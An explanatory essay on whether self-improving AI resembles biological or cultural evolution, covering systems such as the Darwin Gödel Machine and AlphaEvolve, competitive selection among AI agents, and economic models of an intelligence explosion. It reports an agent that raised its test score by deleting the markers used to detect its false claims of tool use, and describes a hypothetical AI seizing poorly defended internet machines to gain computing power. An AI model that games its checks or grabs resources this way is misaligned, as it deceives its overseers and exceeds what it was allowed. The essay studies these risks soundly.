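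There is good reason to include language in the list of transitions, which is about how inheritance works. Other animals can pass on a song or a way of cracking nuts, but human language can express an unlimited number of messages by recombining a few dozen sounds, somewhat as DNA encodes an enormous variety of organisms with four chemical letters. Miles points out that including language can look like self-flattery, since it affected only one species and the other transitions affected anything from thousands to billions. But the list doesn't depend on how many species a transition changed.

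Language fits the list less well in another respect. After several of the earlier transitions, things that had reproduced on their own could reproduce only as part of something larger. A skin cell can't found a new animal, and most worker bees leave no offspring. People depend on their societies in many ways but still have their own children.

Selection at the old level continued after each of these transitions. The cells of an animal still mutate, and those that divide too freely can outgrow their neighbours, which is how cancer develops. Similarly, after people learned through culture to keep cattle, selection favoured those who could digest milk as adults. Hawks emphasises that much recent selection took place in environments people had made. Culture changed what natural selection favoured, and in the case of milk it probably made selection stronger.

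Intelligence has therefore not taken humans outside natural selection. People do often care about things other than fitness, but that is less important. The best-supported claim is that culture now changes human life much faster than genetic evolution does. It is reasonable to call this a break in the pace and mechanism of change, as long as this doesn't imply that natural selection has ended.

Intelligence alone does not explain when the break came. *Homo sapiens* had existed for about 290,000 years before farming, with brains at least as large as those of people today, and for most of that time the population seems to have grown extremely slowly.

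## Is machine self-improvement like genetic evolution, like culture, or like neither?

Over the last 10,000 years, culture has changed human life much faster than genes have. Whether culture or genetic evolution is the better guide to self-improving machines depends on what changes in each process, what selects the changes, and how much of each gain the next generation keeps.

| | Genetic evolution | Human culture | AI development |
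|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | DNA | Knowledge, tools and customs | Code, training data, learned settings and chips |
| Where changes come from | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | People's ideas and copying errors | Engineers and, increasingly, AI systems |
| What decides which changes last | Number of surviving offspring | Usefulness, prestige, habit or force | Test scores, sales and developers' judgement |
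| How a change meets its test | A whole life in the real world | Use, argument or experiment | Usually an automatic test, then use by customers |
| Length of a cycle | About 25 years in humans | Minutes to generations | Hours for a change in code, months for a large new model |
| What the next generation gets | Genes, but nothing the parents learned | Whatever it manages to learn | An exact copy of anything developers keep |

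The largest difference is in inheritance. A new AI system can start with a perfect copy of what an earlier one learned. Neither genes nor culture allows this, so people have to spend years learning what their parents already know.

### Designs, data and cooperation

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of recursive self-improvement and matches each to a process in human history.

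Improvements in an AI system's design can be compared to genetic evolution. The design includes the system's code and the blueprints of its chips. It limits how capable the system could become with ideal data and enough computing power, and determines how efficiently the system uses both. An AI that finds a better way to train neural networks makes this kind of improvement.

An AI can improve in a way that resembles cultural evolution by producing things that save effort later, such as a proof, a software tool or a page of notes. DeepMind's AlphaZero improved this way at chess, shogi and Go while its design stayed the same. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search looked ahead to find better ones. The network then learned to suggest the better moves straight away, so the next search began from better suggestions.

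The third kind, cooperative evolution, comes from division of labour. If Einstein had needed to grow his own food, he could not have developed general relativity, even with every physics book of his time. If specialising saves resources, a group can support more members, who can specialise further. Genewein and colleagues are unsure how much this will matter for AI. Today's specialised agents are often copies of one general model with different instructions, so they gain mostly by working in parallel.

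The comparison with biology is least exact for a network's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. Weights store what the network has learned, much as culture stores what people have learned, but developers can copy weights exactly. Developers can also train a new model on an old model's best answers, so that the new one immediately gives answers that the old one reached only after long work. Humans cannot pass on learning through their genes in this way, so a lifetime of studying mathematics does not give a person's children better genes for it.

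Models that learn from the output of earlier models can also gradually lose variety. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites research on this problem, which is called model collapse. If each model used rare words 10% less often than the one before, then after 20 rounds those words would appear only about 12% as often as at the start. Developers can reduce the problem by mixing in human writing and keeping only model output that passes a check. So although exact copying preserves gains, it does not guarantee that the next round will add any.

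### Why machines can edit their own design

People have bred animals for thousands of years but have hardly changed their own genes on purpose. One reason is that no small set of genes controls intelligence. Anyone who edited an embryo's genes would also have to wait about twenty years to see the adult result, and could not undo a mistake. Many countries forbid such editing.

An AI system's code and weights are files, so an engineer, or another AI system with permission, can copy them, change one line of the copy, run both versions and delete the worse one. A successful change can reach every copy within a day, whereas a useful mutation takes many generations to spread through a population. Genewein and colleagues conclude that changes in design could play a much larger part in AI's improvement than genetic change has played in human improvement since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

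However, it is hard to know what to change in a neural network. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, points out that these networks consist of vast numbers of similar units with little internal structure that people can understand. A developer who wants a model to plan further ahead cannot find its planning component and enlarge it. Training a network on something new also tends to destroy what it learned before. Erden argues that today's methods cannot add knowledge without this loss. That seems too strong, since developers regularly give models new skills, but they have to take deliberate steps to prevent the loss, such as mixing old examples into the new training.

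How easily a machine can improve itself therefore depends on which part it edits. A language model usually works inside an ordinary program that gives it instructions and tools, and testing a new version of that program may take only hours. The code that trains the model is just as easy to edit, but a full test means training another model, which can take months and a lot of money. Most of the model's ability is in its weights. Developers can change these numbers at any time, but nobody understands them well enough to know in general which ones to change.

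### Can engineers always do better than natural selection?

Yudkowsky argues that no stage in improving a mind should be harder for engineers than it was for natural selection, because engineers can plan ahead. To show how slow selection is, he asks readers to imagine that each 2% improvement in car engines since the Ford Model T had needed a thousand generations to spread, with only a 4% chance of spreading at all. He adds that even a problem that took natural selection 10¹⁰⁰ tries "can't be that hard in an absolute sense", because natural selection is so stupid.

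That last point does not follow. A lock with a 100-digit combination has 10¹⁰⁰ possible settings. If nothing happens until every digit is right, a genius can do no better than a machine that guesses. Foresight helps only when a problem contains clues. Most engineering problems do, but some contain many more than others.

Natural selection also had an enormous number of trials. Suppose an insect species has a billion members and takes 1,000 generations to become better at flying. Selection has then tested a trillion bodies, in real wind and among real predators. A laboratory with 1,000 robots, each of which can test one design an hour, would need about 114,000 years to run as many trials. To finish in ten years, its engineers would have to rule out all but about one in 11,000 designs by thinking about them.

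This may partly explain why a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, years before robots could walk reliably over rough ground. Similarly, random mutation and selection improved enzymes where designing them by reasoning had mostly failed, and Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

Engineers are much better placed when they can run the test inside a computer. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games against itself, far more than a human could play in a lifetime. Engineers can also copy evolution's results instead of repeating its search. Yudkowsky notes that if a machine with the intelligence of a mouse proved hard to build, researchers could study real mice. Language models benefit from a similar shortcut because they learn from text that evolved brains produced.

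So his claim probably holds for most steps towards a better mind, but it may not hold for every step. Engineers are most likely to do worse than natural selection at abilities they can improve only through many slow trials in the physical world.

### Does the human jump predict a sudden gain in AI?

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted a "sharp left turn" in AI. At some point, he thought, an AI's abilities would extend far beyond its training. It might master physics or bioengineering without specific practice, just as humans reached the Moon although natural selection had never selected for rocket engineering. Soares also expected that whatever had made the AI behave well in training would not extend equally far. As an example he cited contraception, which shows that humans did not start aiming for more descendants as they became more capable.

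Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the human jump came from an unusual arrangement of two learning processes. Genes change once per generation, while a brain learns throughout life. A brain that adjusted its connections only once a second would do so almost 800 million times in a 25-year generation. But most of what an animal learned was lost when it died, because genes could pass on little of it, until culture gave humans another way to pass it on.

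AI training has no comparable bottleneck, because it changes the network's weights directly and developers save the result. AI therefore cannot repeat the large gain that humans got from retaining more of what they learned.

This is a good reason not to expect AI to make a similar jump merely because humans did, but it doesn't show that escaping the bottleneck was the whole cause of the human jump. Young chimpanzees also learn how to find and process food from older ones, so some animals had partly escaped the bottleneck before humans appeared. Something must have made human culture accumulate so much more, and better brains are one candidate.

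AI may have a smaller bottleneck too. After training, most language models keep the same weights whatever happens in their conversations. A model may work out how to fix an unfamiliar machine with one user, then have to work it out again with the next. Developers recover some of these lessons by saving notes or using conversations as training data. If they found an efficient way to recover nearly all of them, AI might improve quite suddenly. The gain would probably still be smaller than the one humans got from culture, since AI developers already save so much.

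Pope accepts that progress could become very fast if AI systems did AI research. He objects to using human history as evidence for Soares's prediction, and on that point he has the stronger argument. Soares could still be right about AI for reasons unrelated to evolution.

### Programs that improve by selection

Some AI systems now improve through a process modeled on natural selection. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a forerunner, the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the change helps.

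Their system begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets it run commands and edit files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
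4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Any agent in the archive can become a parent again, whereas a lineage that dies out in natural selection is gone for good. The best agent's ancestry included two drops in score, in rounds 4 and 56, and the changes made in those rounds helped only later. An animal that did worse than its parents would usually leave fewer descendants, so such a drop is much harder to get past under natural selection.

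After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, up from 20.0% for the original agent. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, which tests several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon levelled off. This is some evidence that agents that were better at coding were also better at improving agents. But the SWE-bench run took about two weeks and covered only a few generations, so it is not evidence of an explosion.

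Despite its name, the Darwin Gödel Machine resembles culture at least as much as genetic evolution. The agent's tools and working methods improved, for example by replacing particular lines instead of whole files, or by making several attempts and picking the best, but the language model inside it never changed. Similarly, people have improved their tools for 10,000 years with much the same brains. The machine's rules for choosing parent agents and keeping the archive also stayed the same.

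The new methods also worked with a different language model. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the best agent, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench sample, compared with 19.0% for the original agent using the same model. More recent models have scored much higher, so the important result is the size of the gain rather than the score itself.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) used a similar loop at Google DeepMind to improve algorithms rather than the agent itself. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. Language models read some of the earlier programs and suggest changes, and the system scores and stores each result. The team tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

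AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement of its kind in 56 years. Programmers can use the method on blocks within larger tables, so the saving compounds to about 10% for tables with 1,024 rows and columns. AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of the language model it runs on, a small case of recursive self-improvement, although people chose the task and adopted the result.

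The language models make this process much less wasteful than natural selection. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system with smaller models, used millions of suggestions, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system, built outside DeepMind, that uses the same method and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

Several successors change the parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of whole lineages, so an agent can get credit for what its descendants achieve. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) discusses Hyperagents, a system from the same year that can change its own procedure for making changes. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, also from 2026, develops the evaluators along with the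 agents. This last change may be the most important, because a loop can only select for what its evaluator measures.

### The score takes the place of fitness

These loops favour intelligence only where it leads to a higher score, just as natural selection favoured it only where it led to more descendants. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls AlphaEvolve's evaluator the "fitness function". The fitness objection therefore applies to machines too. A system's score may rise because it has become generally more capable, or only because it has adapted to the test.

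Zhang and colleagues checked this by testing the best agent from each run on the other run's benchmark. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost 90% of the gain from the Polyglot run. But the agent from the Polyglot run scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, which is 15% of the gain from the SWE-bench run. The two runs used different language models for the tests, which complicates the comparison. Still, the improvements from the SWE-bench run appear to have been fairly general, while those from the Polyglot run mostly were not. Zhang and colleagues could not have learned this from the scores on the original tests.

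A system can also raise its score without getting better at anything useful. Sakana AI, a company that took part in the work, describes a case on its website. The researchers were trying to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used, and one agent got a high score by removing the markers the test used to detect these claims. This kind of false success cannot occur when guppies are selected for survival, because a fish cannot merely appear to have survived.

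People can make their tests harder to cheat. When AlphaEvolve searched for ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers), its evaluator rounded each candidate's values to whole or half numbers so that approximate answers would not count. But writing a good test can take a lot of effort, because people have to work out exactly what they want even when the search is automatic. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

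Developers have an advantage over natural selection because they can choose which abilities to reward, such as mathematics. Christiano's view that developers select for usefulness depends on this freedom. If they want machines that improve AI, they can reward success at AI research directly. The Darwin Gödel Machine approximates this by rewarding higher coding scores, on the assumption that an agent that codes better will also be better at modifying itself.

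A good test of AI research is harder to build than a good test of coding. A program can check within seconds whether software gives the right answer, but it may take months of training and use to find out whether a research idea leads to a better AI system. A self-improvement loop that needs thousands of trials will therefore tend to use quick tests, which may leave out the abilities that matter most. Genewein and colleagues consider evaluation one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement, especially once systems exceed human ability and people can no longer easily judge their work.

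Using a model to evaluate itself has not solved the problem so far. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that self-improvement loops usually level off quickly, and that without reliable outside feedback, language models often fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. They suspect that models need a much fuller description of their own workings. Nobody has shown that this would be enough, and a model could have an exact description of its workings and still be unable to predict whether an experiment will succeed.

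### Selection among competing AI systems

Selection can also act on AI systems when nobody has set up a self-improvement loop. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread more than others. Web browsers meet all three. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for better browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft then built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome. AI agents will meet the conditions too if companies keep copying and adapting the most successful ones.

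Hendrycks expects this competition to favour selfish agents, by which he means agents whose behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, intentionally or not. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. Suppose breaking a rule earns a company an extra $100,000 a year, and the fine is $1 million. If the chance of getting caught is 5% a year, the expected fine is $50,000 a year, so companies with the less scrupulous agent make more money and can expand. If the chance is 20%, the expected fine is $200,000 and the law-abiding agent does better.

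As the example shows, competition does not always favour selfishness. Lewontin's conditions imply that some kinds of AI will spread more than others, but not which kinds. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a similar objection and compare AI development to domestication. Wolves had to survive on their own, but people chose which dogs bred and often preferred the friendly ones. Customers and developers can likewise choose AI systems that are obedient and honest.

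Hendrycks can answer that buyers are not always free to choose. If a rival's agent is cheaper because it ignores a safety rule, a careful company may have to copy it or lose business. Buyers also can't select for honesty if they can't recognise it, and he notes that an agent that only appears useful may spread just as well as a useful one. Domestication is therefore a better comparison when buyers can see what an agent does and would themselves suffer from its bad behaviour, while his argument is more convincing when the harm is hidden or falls on other people.

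Hendrycks's claim about speed is weaker. He suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a new agent about every four hours. At that rate, it would produce around 170,000 agents in 80 years, many of them in the same generation. Faster computers could raise the number, but the market would still change only after customers noticed that one agent was better and switched to it.

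This last restraint would disappear if AI systems could copy and modify themselves without anyone choosing among them. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that such "feral" systems would be dangerous, because an agent's ability to get itself copied would then matter more than its usefulness to people.

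## When does self-improvement accelerate, and what has been measured?

AI systems could help to improve AI for years without the process ever speeding up. Two effects pull in opposite directions: better AI does more research, but each further improvement takes more research to find. Economists describe both with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain technological progress:

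dA/dt = c × A^φ × L^λ

In AI, A is the level of the software, such as how much useful work a fixed set of computers can do, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects further progress. When φ is below one, a team of fixed size achieves smaller and smaller percentage gains because it finds the easy ideas first. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below one because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

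### Folding in the curve

When people write AI software, L depends on the number and skill of the researchers and has little to do with A. Hominin evolution was roughly similar, with natural selection in place of the researchers. In these terms, Yudkowsky's fossil argument for steady returns is a claim about φ.

Suppose φ is 0.4 and λ is 0.8. If the research staff stays the same size, each doubling of A takes about 1.5 times as long as the last (2^(1−0.4)). A grows at a steady percentage rate only if the staff keeps growing.

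Now suppose AI does all the research. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The speed of progress then grows as A^(φ+λ) instead of A^φ. Each doubling of A requires twice the increase of the last, but A also grows 2^(φ+λ) times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^(φ+λ), or 2^(1−φ−λ), times as long as the one before.

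With φ at 0.4 and λ at 0.8, the sum is 1.2. Each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If λ were 0.4, the sum would be 0.8 and each doubling would take 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as long as the last. When the sum is one, the extra researchers exactly make up for the extra difficulty, and every doubling takes the same time. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year.

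| φ + λ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 42 months | 20 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

In the last row, an infinite series of doublings would take only 7.7 years in total, so according to the equation A would become infinite at that point. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects this to happen. The equation would stop being accurate before then.

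### Stall or explosion?

Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *Hard Takeoff* compares recursive self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. He predicted that a self-improving AI would either stall or take off, arguing that anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

One reader objected that the growth rate in the bond equation can take any value, so nothing divides fast growth from slow. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff when he also thought that no mathematics could predict its path. Yudkowsky answered that he was predicting only that AI would miss "the human timescale keyhole". He thought that most possible speeds of self-improvement were either very slow or too fast for people to follow, just as most of the universe is far too hot or far too cold for people to live in.

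The equation supports half of this. Progress stays exactly exponential only if φ + λ is exactly one, and there is no obvious reason it should be. But a sum near one is enough to keep progress on a human timescale for years. In the table, a thousandfold improvement takes about six years when the sum is 1.2 and about twenty when it is 0.8. If the sum were 2, each doubling would take half as long as the last, and the explosion would be over within two years. So the forecast holds only if the sum is well away from one.

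Yudkowsky later used computer chips as an example. Suppose chip speeds double every 18 months while people design the chips. If the designers ran on the chips, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9 and the one after that 4.5, and speeds would become infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe these figures, but he argues that if chips had been getting harder to improve quickly enough to prevent such an explosion, human engineers could not have kept up exponential progress, which they did.

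This conclusion is premature because the number of engineers was growing. If φ and λ are both 0.4, a company can sustain exponential progress by hiring more and more people, but progress will slow once AI does the research on a fixed set of computers. Yudkowsky himself notes that Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours into its chips, but he adds that chip power doubled in less time than the investment did. This is better evidence for his view, because it means that each doubling of effort produced more than one doubling of results.

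### Estimating the returns

If a research staff grows steadily, A eventually doubles λ/(1−φ) times for each doubling of the staff. This ratio is above one exactly when φ + λ is above one. Researchers can therefore use the history of human research to look for signs of a future acceleration before AI takes over the work.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a version of this ratio called r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. It gives the example of an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two copies. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If those two doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three last 2, 1.5 and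 about 1.1 months, and all later ones finish within eight months of the start. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

The empirical estimates come largely from Epoch, a research group that compared growth in the efficiency of several kinds of software with growth in the number of researchers. The last column of the table is calculated from each value of r.

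| Software | Estimate of r | Length of each doubling relative to the last, if AI did the research |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 77% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 82% |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 94% |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 119% |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI. Its plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both slowing and acceleration. They also report that a preliminary analysis by Epoch found a value at least as high for language models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* presents estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models that also fall on both sides of one, and warns that the data behind them are very imperfect. For example, a count of researchers leaves out changes in their ability. The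 image recognition figure also measures training efficiency, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently a trained system runs.

Progress could be fast at first whatever the value of r. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months with human researchers. The computers used to train a leading model can afterwards run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expect that number to reach millions. Fully automating the research might therefore cut the doubling time to a month or two straight away, even if progress then slowed.

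If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year, so even slowing progress could for a while be faster than anything people are used to. If r were 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that there is about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. They measure these years at the recent overall pace, which includes growth in computing power as well as better software. These guesses rest on the same uncertain returns, so they aren't independent evidence for those returns.

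### More researchers or better ones?

Doubling the efficiency of AI gives a company twice as many automated researchers, but it doesn't make them more intelligent. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an explosion of this kind in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, where AI labour is computing power multiplied by AI efficiency. Ord points out that this is an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since automated researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

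*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both kinds of improvement. In its equations, better technology lets each unit of computing power do more research and also shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. The tasks complement one another, so extra work on one cannot fully make up for too little work on another.

Suppose that every research task is essential, and that AI does 90% of the work instantly but people have to do the other 10%. If all the human researchers move to the remaining tasks, research goes ten times as fast. Another million copies of the same AI would not speed it up further. A more capable AI that took over half of the remaining tasks would double the pace.

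Modelling intelligence itself is harder because it has no agreed scale. Ord gives the example of chess ratings, where an advantage of 100 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.8. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct, so whether AI progress counts as accelerating can depend on which measure is used.

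### Computing power and experiments

Human and AI researchers both need computers to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how easily more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is high when one input can easily replace another.

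Suppose thinking and computing power count equally in a laboratory's research, and AI supplies a hundred times as much thinking while computing power stays the same. Under a standard formula for combining the two, research output rises about thirtyfold if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, output nearly doubles, and more thinking cannot raise it beyond double. If σ is zero, output does not rise.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ with two models. In their baseline model, computing power and labour are strong substitutes, so a fixed stock of computers need not prevent an explosion. Their other model accounts for the growing computing power needed for experiments at the scale of the most advanced systems, and gives a σ of about zero. The estimates differ because if a company's computing power grows tenfold and the models it wants to test also grow tenfold, it can't run any more full-size experiments.

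The dispute is therefore largely about whether small experiments are a good guide to what will work in large models. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge having limited data, especially on computing power for research and on wages, and plan randomised trials to measure σ better.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training, so a fixed set of computers could run more and more of them as the software improved. This is a good answer if the experiments stay about the same size, but a weaker one if each new generation of AI has to be larger than the last, because the computing power saved then goes into making the AI larger instead of running more experiments.

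An AI might also obtain more computers. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements, but then rents a great deal of computing power or takes over poorly defended machines on the internet. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five. Yudkowsky compares this to adding uranium to a pile until the reaction sustains itself.

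In Jones's equation, however, a one-time gain of this kind shortens every later doubling by the same factor and leaves φ + λ unchanged. An AI whose progress was slowing down would speed up and then slow down again. The comparison with uranium works only if more computers also raise one of the exponents, for example because a larger AI can have kinds of ideas that a smaller one can't.

Software is also only part of what drives AI progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold, which multiply to about elevenfold. If AI doubled the pace of work on algorithms, that factor would rise from three to nine and the total to about 34. Overall progress would then be only 45% faster on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps mean equal percentage gains.

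### The length of each round

In the equation, improvement is continuous, but AI improves in steps, because someone has to design, train and test each new version. Ord shows that if every step takes at least three months, A cannot become infinite within ten years, because there can be no more than 40 steps and each makes a finite improvement, however large. A can still grow faster than exponentially. For it to become infinite in a limited time, the steps would have to shrink towards zero length fast enough for an endless series of them to fit into that time.

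Ord thinks the steps are very unlikely to shrink that far. Some loops, such as rewriting the program around a model, can take seconds, but developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. The fastest loops leave most of the system unchanged, so they would probably soon run out of improvements.

He finds a different course more plausible. If each round improves AI by 20%, and automation gradually shortens the rounds from a year to a month, growth speeds up from 20% a year to about ninefold a year. Once the rounds cannot get shorter, growth continues at that rate and eventually levels off as AI approaches some limit. People living through the first phase would see real acceleration, but nothing would become infinite.

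They would also find it hard to tell what was coming. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is faster than exponential, but Ord notes that this pattern could continue forever without A becoming infinite at any date. Short-run measurements are therefore limited evidence about whether an explosion is under way.

Near the border between accelerating and slowing progress, the measurements are probably too rough to tell the two apart. In the earlier table, the second doubling takes 10.4 months if progress is accelerating and 13.8 months if it is slowing. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate by Epoch that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which includes both figures.

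AI could be hard to manage even if research did not keep accelerating. If automation made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would still bring as much progress as ten years did before.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to compare the loop's current strength with the strength it would need. They add up two feedbacks. In the first, which corresponds to φ, existing algorithms directly affect the development of new ones. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI then improves the algorithms.

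The strength of this second loop is the product of the strengths of its links. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.8% more capable, and a 1% gain in AI capability speeds up work on algorithms by 0.5%, the loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If φ is also 0.4, the two add up to 0.8, and progress will slow down unless people or computers are added from outside. Self-sustaining acceleration needs a total above one.

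Because the strengths of the links multiply together, one weak link weakens the whole loop. A shortage of good training data could prevent better algorithms from producing more capable AI. If agents can't judge which ideas are worth trying, the work could have to wait for human researchers. AI could also become much better at optimising AI software without becoming much more useful in the rest of the economy. The strength of a link can change as AI improves, so acceleration need not last.

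Cunningham and colleagues measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% a point since coding agents appeared. A ten-point rise would make research about four times as productive at 15% a point, and about 2.4 times as productive at 9%.

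They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is probably not under way, but that one could begin soon because the 9% has been rising lately. Both figures are rough. Reports about engineers are hard to convert into research productivity, because writing code is only part of the job. If coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it twice as fast, the whole job speeds up by only 25%.

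### What laboratories and outsiders have found

Anthropic is one of two AI companies that have published figures about their own research. In September 2026, it reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the increase.

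In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern". It means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. This claim also rests on the company's own measurements. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

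AI agents did less well in an outside test of research without a well-defined goal. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. The test can't show how often agents fail, because it had only two case studies and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way. It does suggest that engineering and producing research that experts accept are different abilities, and OpenAI's definition of an intern mainly requires engineering.

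The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that an intelligence explosion has begun. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he interprets the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. If he is right, recent models have become better at many things without becoming much better at the research needed for AI to improve itself. His interpretation is independent, but it relies on OpenAI's own measurements.

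Most of these figures measure AI's share of the work, not whether each gain leads to a larger one. Suppose AI takes over a quarter of all research tasks and the human researchers spread themselves over the rest. Research output rises by a third. If the next improvement also takes a third more research to find, it will take just as long as the last one. AI's share of the work could keep rising in this way for years while the pace of progress stayed the same.

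Detecting acceleration would require data that companies mostly do not publish. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to disclose how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ord suggests also requiring companies to report how long each round of training takes.
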